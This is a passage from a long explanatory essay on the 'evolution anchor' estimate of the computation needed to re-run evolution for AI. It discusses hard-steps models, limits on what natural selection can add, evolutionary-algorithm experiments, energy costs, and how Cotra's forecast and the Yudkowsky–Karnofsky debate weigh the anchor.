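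They argue that waits could be long because some transitions might have needed several rare things at once. If a transition requires a particular combination of N two-way choices, its rate falls as 2^−N. They suggest that this may apply to language, if the ability to build sentences inside sentences depended on a specific set of genetic variants that were useless separately. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, as the eye did, because each improvement helped its speakers. On that view, there was a smooth path to language and the wait need not have been long. The difficulty of evolving language matters more for the multiplier than that of any earlier transition, because a programmer who starts with neurons still has to reach language.

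Simulating 1/p separate planets may also be a wasteful way to repeat hard steps. As long as the chance of completing n hard steps is small, it is proportional to t^n, so simulating one planet for ten times as long makes success 10^n times as likely. A real planet has limited time because its star changes, but a programmer can keep a simulated sun steady for any length of time.

If intelligence requires three equally hard steps, and a planet has one chance in 10^12 of completing them all while it is habitable, starting again after each failure would take 10^12 planets on average. One planet that kept running and never lost a completed step would finish in about 16,500 habitable lifetimes on average. With only one hard step, continuing would take about as long as starting again, and only one hard step may remain after the first neurons evolve.

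On real planets, disasters can undo evolutionary steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models this effect. In one version there are six hard steps, and more complex life is more vulnerable. A vulnerable species must reach the next step before the next disaster, so observers arise in histories where these steps came in quick succession. The hard steps then bunch together towards the present instead of being evenly spaced. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect.

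This weakens the limit on recent hard steps, because several could have happened in the last 500 million years. Shulman and Bostrom considered the same objection in 2012 and expected plausible rates of catastrophe to make only a modest difference. For a re-run, extra hard steps would raise the multiplier, but the programmer could leave out asteroid impacts.

### A history without hard steps

Some critics of the model think no hard steps are needed. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) compiled eight published lists of candidate steps, all of which included the origin of humans. They argue that each of the main candidates may have been fairly probable once the environment allowed it, and that we appeared late in Earth's habitable period because the planet took most of its history to become suitable for us.

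Oxygen is their main example. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago. On this account, Carter's coincidence can be explained without luck, because life slowly changed the planet by producing oxygen.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. About 100 million years ago, for instance, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own equivalent of chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. They think palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin if those species had lived and died out a billion years ago. In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may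 have prevented others from making the same transition, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues also find precursors of nearly every human mental ability in other animals, which makes a special final leap to human intelligence less likely.

If Mills and colleagues are right, the multiplier after the first neurons is probably close to 1. Oxygen alone does not prove this, since it had been high enough for about 400 million years before people appeared. But a step can take that long without being hard. If intelligence took 400 million years on average, a planet with 1.4 billion years of high oxygen would produce it 97% of the time. Mills and colleagues claim only to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

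In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that each known transition might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The big transitions are spaced roughly evenly, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, while a series of environmental delays would match it only by coincidence.

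He also points out that we see no civilisations spreading across the sky, and infers that they arise only about once per million galaxies. Without hard steps, something else has to make them rare. He suggests a "try-once" step, in which a system settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one. Mills and colleagues expect civilisations like ours to be common on planets that are old enough, so he argues that this step would have to lie between our present stage and visible expansion into space, and be extremely unlikely to go well. A barrier there would add nothing to the multiplier, because a re-run only has to get as far as people.

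The spacing of the major transitions in Earth's evolution is some evidence for hard steps, meaning steps that are very unlikely to happen on any given planet. But neither the spacing nor the lack of visible alien civilizations shows that any hard step came after the first neurons. If life begins on only one planet in a million galaxies, that alone would explain why we see no other civilizations, and a simulation that starts with a working nervous system could still evolve intelligence on its first run.

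## What engineered selection could save

Even if one run is enough, an engineer would not have to repeat all the inefficiencies of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom list several that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily.

### Inefficiencies an engineer could avoid

Much of natural selection acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving against each other without making any animal cleverer. Intelligence also has drawbacks, such as higher energy consumption and slower maturation, which can outweigh its benefits. Where most animals die young, few live long enough to benefit much from learning. An engineer could leave out the parasites, keep every creature fed, and let those that score best on intelligence tests reproduce. The billionaire in "Crystal Nights" interferes with his creatures' evolution with a similar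 aim.

Animal breeding theory gives a rough idea of how much this might save. If intelligence has a correlation of r with the number of offspring an animal leaves, natural selection improves it only about r times as fast as equally strong direct selection would. Direct selection would be ten times faster if intelligence explained 1% of the variation in number of offspring (r = 0.1), and a hundred times faster if it explained 0.01% (r = 0.01). The saving could be much larger for periods when intelligence reduced the number of offspring, because natural selection then selected against it.

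However, the engineer needs a good test of intelligence, and evolving programs tend to exploit bad ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects examples. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their speed, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some became tall towers that scored well by falling over.

Survival is also a noisy test, as Cotra points out. By a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a large population. A mutation that raises it by 3% therefore disappears about 94% of the time. When such a mutation does spread through a population of 100,000, it takes about 770 generations, or 77 million animals, although selection can act on other mutations in the same animals. An engineer could test each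 mutant repeatedly and copy a successful one into the whole population at once. But the tests would have to measure more than survival, because detecting a 3% advantage by counting offspring takes several thousand trials.

Evolution also keeps repeating mutations that have reliably been lethal, which an engineer could record and avoid. This would save little in an estimate based on neurons, because many lethal mutations kill the embryo before it has a working brain. Even if nine-tenths of simulated neurons belonged to organisms with these mutations, leaving them out would reduce the estimate by only one order of magnitude.

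Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection does not use statistical similarities between mutations. For example, if strengthening several connections in one part of a brain has helped, strengthening another nearby is a promising change to try next. A program can learn such patterns and use them to choose its mutations.

Finally, a population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists. An engineer could keep some inferior variants for further exploration, or use tests that gradually become harder. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested an extreme version of the first idea with simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When they scored robots on how close they got to the exit, evolution kept favouring robots that drove into dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they instead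 rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. This worked in a small maze with a limited number of places to end up, but a brain has vastly more ways to behave differently without being any more intelligent.

Nobody knows how much these improvements would save together, so Shulman and Bostrom consider savings of anywhere from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude possible. Suppose direct selection saved a factor of 10, avoiding lethal mutations saved another factor of 10, and scoring a creature after an hour instead of a month saved a factor of 700. Together these would save a factor of 70,000, or almost five orders of magnitude. A saving of five orders is therefore easy to imagine, but reaching 25 would require another 20 orders from other improvements.

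### How much information selection can add

One way to judge the larger figures is to ask how much information selection can put into a genome. Robert Worden measures this information in bits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection continues until every animal has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit, because selection has reduced two equally likely eye colors to one.

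In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection adds at most about one bit of information per generation if a population doubles and then half of it dies. In 1995 Worden extended this limit to species that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the long-term gain as less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation if each pair has N offspring, which means a limit of about one bit with four offspring per pair and three bits with 16.

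The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for sexual reproduction. In his model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits start at random. Animals then have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so keeping the better half raises the average by about 40.

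Without sex, offspring are copies of one parent apart from a few mutations, so the population soon consists of near-identical relatives with little variation left to select. Good mutations from different families can never combine, and progress falls to roughly one bit per generation. If offspring instead mix the genomes of two parents, each generation again has a wide spread of scores, and selection can keep adding bits in proportion to √G. In this example, sex lets the population approach a perfect genome in roughly 200 generations instead of about 5,000. With a genome of 10^8 bits, a sexual population could gain around 10,000 bits per generation.

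Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is additive absurdly unrealistic. One broken enzyme can ruin a whole chain of chemical reactions, so the enzymes' effects on fitness multiply. Multiplication alone does not invalidate the model, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and ranking animals by that sum selects the same half. Features that are useless until many parts are in place are a more serious problem, because mixing genomes can break up a good combination as easily as it can create one.

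Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They compare the probability ψ of each outcome under selection with its probability φ without selection:

**information in bits = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)**

If two versions of a gene would be equally likely without selection, and selection makes one of them 90% likely, the gene contains about half a bit. They proved that

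**bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C**

where N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how much the animals differ in relative fitness w, and is the average of w log₂ w over the population. If the better half of a population reproduces equally and the rest does not reproduce at all, C is 1.

This limit can be N times higher than the early ones, depending on how strongly selection acts on each gene. Very strong selection yields as little as one bit per unit of C, because much of its effect is to make a gene spread faster rather than make it more likely to spread in the end. Weak selection on many genes at once can yield up to N bits per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with C at only 0.03 could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome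 in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this happened, partly because some selection must have been stronger and less efficient.

The amount of information that selection can preserve against new mutations is also disputed. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started from a limit of about one bit per generation for mammals. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he combined this with a mutation rate of 10^−8 per base and concluded that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes. On Hledík and colleagues' figures, weak selection could maintain far more than a whole genome, so other factors probably set the limit. How to measure this information also remains an open question. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, called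 reproductive information, which is closely related to ordinary measures of information when organisms occur in the proportions that natural selection predicts.

### What 10^41 operations produced

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases of two bits each, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits or 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. This is less than a gigabyte and would fit on an old memory stick. Dividing the evolution anchor by it gives

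**10^41 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^9 bits) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit**

A computer running at 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 500,000 years for each bit of the human genome. The time per useful bit is longer, because less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection, though Hledík and colleagues point out that the rest may also contain some information. But the 10^41 operations also shaped the genomes of all other animals, so attributing them all to the human genome exaggerates the waste.

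Hledík and colleagues' limit also gives a minimum number of tests for an engineer who relies on selection alone. In an evolutionary algorithm, N is the number of candidates tested in each generation. With sexual reproduction and the better half surviving, selection gains at most two bits per test. Filling a genome of 6 × 10^9 bits therefore takes at least 3 × 10^9 tests. If each test simulated a human brain for 20 years at Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be

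**3 × 10^9 tests × 6 × 10^23 FLOP per test ≈ 2 × 10^33 FLOP**

which is nearly eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. This is an ideal that no real search is likely to approach, since most tests would yield much less than two bits. But it shows that the limits on information leave plenty of room for a saving of 5 orders, and perhaps 10.

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude looks much less plausible. It would reduce Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neuron models from 3 × 10^44 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP, leaving 10^10 FLOP for each of the 3 × 10^9 tests. That would run a human-sized brain of such neurons for about a ten-thousandth of a second. Most of the tests could use much smaller brains, but even if only one in a hundred used a human-sized brain, that brain could run for only about a hundredth of a second. To save that much, an engineer would probably have to select far more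 harshly, evolve a design that needs far less information than our genome can hold, or supply most of the information by some method other than selection.

Stronger selection helps only up to a point. If one candidate in 1,024 reproduces, C rises from 1 to 10 and the minimum number of tests falls to a tenth. But Hledík and colleagues warn that very strong selection removes genetic diversity and reduces long-term progress.

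The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard they are to find. Worden argues that selection can have added only a little design information to the human brain in the past two million years, at most 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) at one bit per generation and 20 years per generation. A search could find those bits easily if each brought a small improvement, but if just 40 of them did nothing until all were present, blind search would need about 10^12 trials.

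### Rewarding the intermediate steps

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested how much intermediate improvements matter. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Each run started with a program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs that performed logic functions on numbers earned extra processor time, which let them copy themselves faster.

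The most complex function, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks the places where they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, along with other instructions to move the numbers around. Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions. Performing the simplest doubled a program's processor time, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

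| What earned extra processor time | Populations that evolved EQU | Average number of program variants tested per population |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 | 12 million |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 | 22 million |

The populations with a single reward failed even though they tested more variants. In the successful populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it relied on many earlier mutations. No particular simpler function was essential. Some of the earlier mutations were harmful when they appeared, so a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed some of the routes evolution took.

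The search produced one success for about every 27 million variants with all the rewards in place, but none in more than a billion variants without the intermediate rewards. The intermediate rewards therefore made the search at least ten times more efficient, but the experiment does not show whether the real factor was a hundred or many trillions.

Lenski and colleagues could reward the intermediate steps because they already knew which functions were simpler than EQU. Nobody has a similar list of steps from a worm to a person. Practical experience with evolutionary algorithms suggests that this kind of knowledge is hard to do without. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, observed that genetic algorithms had played only a modest role as design tools despite their apparent promise. According to *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute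 to the Design Debate?*, evolutionary algorithms generally work well only after a lot of adjustment, and only on problems with suitable properties. Human understanding of the problem therefore replaces some of the computation that an engineer saves.

### Evolution without a fixed goal

An alternative is open-ended evolution, in which the programmer sets no final goal and hopes that new abilities will keep appearing, as they have on Earth. In practice such systems tend to stall. An early example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, starting from an ancestor of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that copied themselves using their neighbours' code, followed by hosts that resisted them. But Tierra did not go on to produce ever more complex organisms. Shorter programs copied themselves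 faster, so selection often favoured simplicity, and the environment offered few other ways to survive and reproduce.

Later researchers tried to prevent stalling by changing the challenges. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues evolved obstacle courses together with the two-legged robots that had to cross them. The program kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and sometimes moved a robot to a different course. The robots eventually crossed courses that the same learning method could not master when it started with them. This is good evidence for Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion to use gradually harder tests, although the courses contained only a few kinds of obstacle, such as stumps, gaps and rough ground.

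In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding program repeatedly rewrite its own code with a language model's help. They kept an archive of earlier versions, so that an unpromising version could still become the ancestor of a better one. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the program solved on one software benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The improvement was much smaller when each new version could build only on the latest one.

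In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to defeat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written opponents they had never faced. So an arms race can produce general ability, and an engineer who removed every arms race to save computation might lose a useful source of it. But programs from separate runs also grew more alike in behavior, which suggests that they were converging on one good strategy instead of finding new ones indefinitely.

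These experiments are too short to show that evolution can keep producing new abilities without limit. If it stalls in artificial worlds, more computation will not help much until someone finds out why. An estimate such as 10^41 FLOP assumes that the engineer has solved this problem.

### The cost compared with gradient descent

Gradient descent needs only one backward pass through a network to work out how to adjust every parameter, at roughly twice the cost of running the network once. Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, get similar information by trial and error. They make N copies of a network, add random changes ε to the parameters θ of each copy, and give each a score r. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method, the parameters then move towards the changes that scored well:

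**new θ = old θ + α × (1/N) × Σ r ε**

Here α sets the size of the step, and r is adjusted so that below-average copies push the parameters the other way.

The estimated direction is noisy because each test measures only how good one random combination of changes was. For a network with d parameters, the squared error after N tests is roughly d/N times the squared size of the true gradient. A network with a billion parameters could therefore need a billion tests to reduce the error to the size of the gradient, whereas gradient descent needs one backward pass. In practice the disadvantage can be much smaller, because often only a few directions matter.

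*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared evolution strategies on Atari video games with a gradient-based method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much experience, but about a third as much computation for the same amount of experience. A one-hour run on 720 processor cores used about as much computation as a published one-day run of the gradient-based method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies were competitive because the gradient-based method also had to estimate its gradient from noisy trial and error.

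When an exact gradient is available, however, evolution strategies can be much slower than gradient descent. OpenAI's blog post about the same work reported that they could be up to 1,000 times slower at learning to recognise handwritten digits. This is one of the few direct measurements of what a gradient saves, and the problem is tiny by modern standards.

Evolution strategies have since been applied to much larger models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust all the parameters of language models that had billions of them. Many researchers had thought this impractical, but it needed a population of only about 30. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

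Qiu and colleagues started with models that gradient descent had already trained on enormous amounts of text, so evolution only had to adjust abilities that were mostly present. That is probably why 30 copies were enough. The result therefore does not show that evolution can find intelligence with little computation. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) made large populations run about a hundred times faster and trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. Training from scratch is closer to re-running evolution, but gradient descent remains the standard method for training large models.

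Cotra's hypotheses imply a much larger advantage. Her median estimates for training a brain-like network with gradient descent run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, 3 to 10 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The low end assumes the model gets useful feedback within minutes. If it has to learn abilities that natural selection shaped through generations lasting years, each piece of feedback may require years of simulated experience. These figures are extrapolations, and nobody has trained the same general intelligence by both gradient descent and evolution.

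Researchers have measured only modest savings: at least a factor of ten from intermediate rewards in Avida, a thirteenfold higher success rate in the maze, and up to a factor of 1,000 from exact gradients on handwritten digits. These figures should not be multiplied together, because they come from different problems and the methods partly overlap. For example, a gradient already rewards small improvements. Any saving of 10 orders of magnitude or more in a search for general intelligence is conjecture.

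### Human data instead of a re-run

Some recent systems combine evolution with a trained model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind program that evolves computer code. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes, and the system keeps promising versions as the basis for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

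Mutations proposed by a trained model are much better than random ones. A random edit to a program usually breaks it, while a language model can suggest a known technique or fix an obvious mistake. Better models also seem to need fewer attempts. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, Google DeepMind's similar system from 2023, used millions. This suggests that about a thousand times fewer proposals are needed, though the problems differed and each proposal from a larger model takes more computation.

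However, such systems start with the results of evolution. Gemini learned to program from code and text written by people, whose brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the amount of computation the search uses about how much it would take to find intelligence from scratch. The same is true of the coding program in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text, a "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has built the necessary abilities into its brain. A neural network starts with random parameters, and pretraining is a practical way to give it a similar head start with today's technology.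 Reinforcement learning can then build on what the network learned in pretraining. Karpathy also stressed that animals come from evolution, while language models come from imitating what people put on the internet.

Patel objected that evolution mostly gives us a way to acquire knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The size of the genome supports him. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has at most one bit for every 17,000 of them, far too little to specify their individual strengths. Evolution must have found a compact recipe for a brain that learns from experience. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and develops general mechanisms for learning and reasoning. He suspects that the knowledge sometimes gets in the way, and would like to remove much of it while keeping the mechanisms.

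Human text could save an enormous amount of computation if it is enough to produce those mechanisms. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 15 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. But that difference does not measure how much less computation evolution could take, because the model was not an AGI and Meta did not have to produce the people who wrote the text. Even if training on human data leads to AGI, that will not show that premise 3″ is true.

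## What the figures mean for hardware, energy and forecasts

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is 2 × 10^14 times larger, a gap of about 14 orders of magnitude. Companies rarely publish figures for their newest models, so there may have been larger runs since. Even a run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would leave a gap of about 11 orders of magnitude.

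The gap has been closing quickly. In 2022 Epoch AI compared the anchor with PaLM, a Google language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost 17 orders of magnitude less. Just over three years later, Grok 4 took 200 times as much as PaLM, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. At that pace, a training run would reach the anchor's 10^41 FLOP around 2046, and Shulman and Bostrom's total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP for simple neuron models five years after that.

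In 2012, the same kind of extrapolation implied a wait of a century or longer. The new estimate is shorter because training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Companies have bought more chips and run them for longer, both of which use more energy.

### The energy a re-run would use

A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 700 watts. At that efficiency, the evolution anchor requires

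**10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 joules**

The run would use about as much energy as the world now uses in 170 million years, at about 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources. Finishing the run within a year would take 25,000 times as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in that time.

Better chips would help, but not enough to make the extrapolation feasible. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while chips become twice as efficient every two years, the energy for each run grows about 3.5-fold a year. Grok 4's run took at least 5 × 10^14 joules by the same arithmetic, so after about 11 years a single run would use as much energy as the whole world now uses in a year. That run would perform about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is still more than six orders of magnitude short.

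Physics also limits how efficient ordinary chips can become. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each FLOP involves 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, a perfect chip would perform between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Present world energy use needed for 10^41 FLOP | FLOP from 1% of a year's world energy |
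|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI chips | 10^12 | 170 million years | 6 × 10^30 |
| As efficient as a human brain (10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts) | 5 × 10^13 | 3 million years | 3 × 10^32 |
| Perfect chips at room temperature | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | 50 to 500 years | 2 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^37 |

The last column shows how much computation an engineer would have to save. Even a project that used 1% of the world's energy for a year, with perfect chips, could re-run evolution only if the search took 5,000 to 50,000 times less computation than Cotra's central figure for the evolution anchor. Direct selection, shorter tests and avoiding lethal mutations might plausibly save that much together. With present chips, the search would have to take about ten orders of magnitude less computation, and nobody has demonstrated a reduction close to that in a search for general intelligence.

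Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy. The limit is also lower for a colder computer, but on Earth the refrigeration would use up the energy saved. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, so re-running evolution on one would have to wait for the distant future.

### The anchor's weight in the forecast

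Cotra's forecast weighted each of her six hypotheses and allowed for later progress in chips, algorithms and spending. It therefore did not assume that anyone would perform 10^41 operations on 2020 chips.

To assign the weights, Cotra first estimated a probability of about 10% that a transformative model would take more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. She then estimated an 80% probability that the amount of computation predicted by the most demanding neural-network hypothesis, or less, would be enough. She gave the remaining 10% to the evolution anchor.

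| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability that this or a cheaper one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | 10% | |

Cotra writes that the evolution hypothesis, or one that requires less computation, would "very likely" work with the methods of 2020. She puts the probability at 90%, but 80 of those percentage points come from the less demanding hypotheses, which involve training neural networks or imitating a human childhood. The 90% is therefore not her confidence that re-running evolution would succeed. The estimate also assumes that researchers already have suitable data and environments.

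One of her reasons is that machine learning had made good progress on abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. This is decent evidence that engineers can beat evolution on particular tasks. But AlphaStar first learned from records of human games, and it could only play StarCraft II, whereas a jellyfish has to find food and stay alive.

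Her other main reason is the size of the number. It was almost 20 orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, enough to train a model over eight orders of magnitude larger than any that existed, on far more data than the trends implied it would need. Few experts had considered what such a run could do, so she doubted they could confidently say it would fail. That is a fair reply to someone who is sure it would fail, but it only weakly supports being 90% confident in the run.

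She describes two ways the long-horizon hypothesis could be too optimistic, and both would also matter for evolution. Training might get stuck at a local optimum, however much computation it used. Or training might work but need a far larger model than she assumed, perhaps because the human brain is much more powerful than we think. For the 10% of cases beyond the evolution anchor, she assumed no transformative AI would arrive this century.

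The evolution anchor looks hopelessly expensive, yet Holden Karnofsky's summary, *The "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, reports that even this "very conservative" analysis gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, for which Cotra wrote the report. The result depends on her assumptions about progress. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and spending on a training run to rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's output. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. A trillion-dollar run late this century could therefore perform

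**10^17 FLOP per dollar × 10^6 × 10^12 dollars = 10^35 FLOP**

This is a million times too little, so better algorithms have to make up the difference. Cotra expected them to halve the computation needed every two to three years. At that rate, a millionfold reduction would take 20 halvings, or 40 to 60 years.

On Cotra's assumptions, a run that achieves the same result as evolution with about a millionth of the computation becomes affordable by 2100. So Karnofsky is not literally right when he writes, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that by then it should be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history. Even the smaller run requires performing 10^23 FLOP for a dollar. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^7 joules, so this takes chips over a thousand times more efficient than today's.

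It is also doubtful that the expected algorithmic progress applies to evolution. Cotra based that forecast mainly on a study of image classifiers, which researchers train by gradient descent. Someone who thinks gradient descent will fail and only evolution will work can't count on the same rate of improvement.

Alexander gave the evolution anchor 20% weight, limited spending to 0.1% of output, and assumed slower economic growth and hardware progress but faster algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median date for transformative AI only from 2052 to about 2065, but under the evolution hypothesis alone, transformative AI probably would not arrive this century.

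The evolution anchor has little effect on the overall forecast. It has 10% weight and a 50% chance of success by 2100, so it contributes about five percentage points of the model's 78% probability for that date. Removing it and sharing its weight among the other outcomes would raise the probability of transformative AI before 2050 from 47% to at most 52%.

### Whether biology constrains engineers

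Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary conversation with several forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much a project will need. He says an engineer who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind that used fewer operations per second than a human brain.

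His technical argument is that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A chip can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in sequence, but a slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a long sequence, because each step may depend on the last. Some tasks should therefore take far fewer operations on a chip. This is a good reason to doubt that running a mind must take as much computation as a brain performs, but it is much weaker evidence about the computation needed to find a mind's design.

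Yudkowsky also compares computation with electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and brains use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they understand neither process. Karnofsky replies, in a passage Alexander quotes, that he would take an estimate based on power seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and no better measure existed. His argument for using computation seems right for neural networks, whose performance has improved fairly predictably with the computation used to train them, but no such record exists for simulated evolution.

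In a scene of the conversation set around 2006, someone proposes the computation performed by evolution as an estimate for AGI. A character representing Open Philanthropy later says this could be recognized as an overestimate only in hindsight, because gradient descent turned out to need less computation. Yudkowsky replies that he thought the figure was ridiculous at the time, though he had not foreseen gradient descent. The method appealed to people because it did not require them to know how to design a mind, but he expected researchers to learn something about that before anyone could run that much computation. He thinks estimates based on the gradient descent of 2020 will fail in the same way.

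In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepts much of this. He suspects the person in the 2006 scene may have meant the figure as a soft upper bound, and he reads Cotra's report the same way. By the time a brute-force method becomes affordable, someone will probably have used it or found something cheaper. A forecaster can use this reasoning without knowing what the cheaper method will be.

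Karnofsky therefore uses the anchors to estimate the latest that transformative AI is likely to arrive. He gives it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He bases the 2100 figure partly on the evolution anchor and partly on researchers having had 80 years by then to solve other problems. He lowered his probabilities somewhat because he thinks anyone predicting something so dramatic has a burden of proof.

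Yudkowsky replied that the upper-bound argument assumes the brute-force method works at all. He expected a scaled-up GPT design, trained with the methods of the day, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design could probably work, given decades more innovation.

The evolution anchor is in one respect less vulnerable to this objection than the neural-network hypotheses, because natural evolution has produced intelligence at least once. But a simulation could fail where natural evolution succeeded, because its world might be too simple or its way of encoding brains might make improvements too rare. In that case, 10^41 operations would not produce intelligence, and the figure would not be an upper bound on the computation needed.

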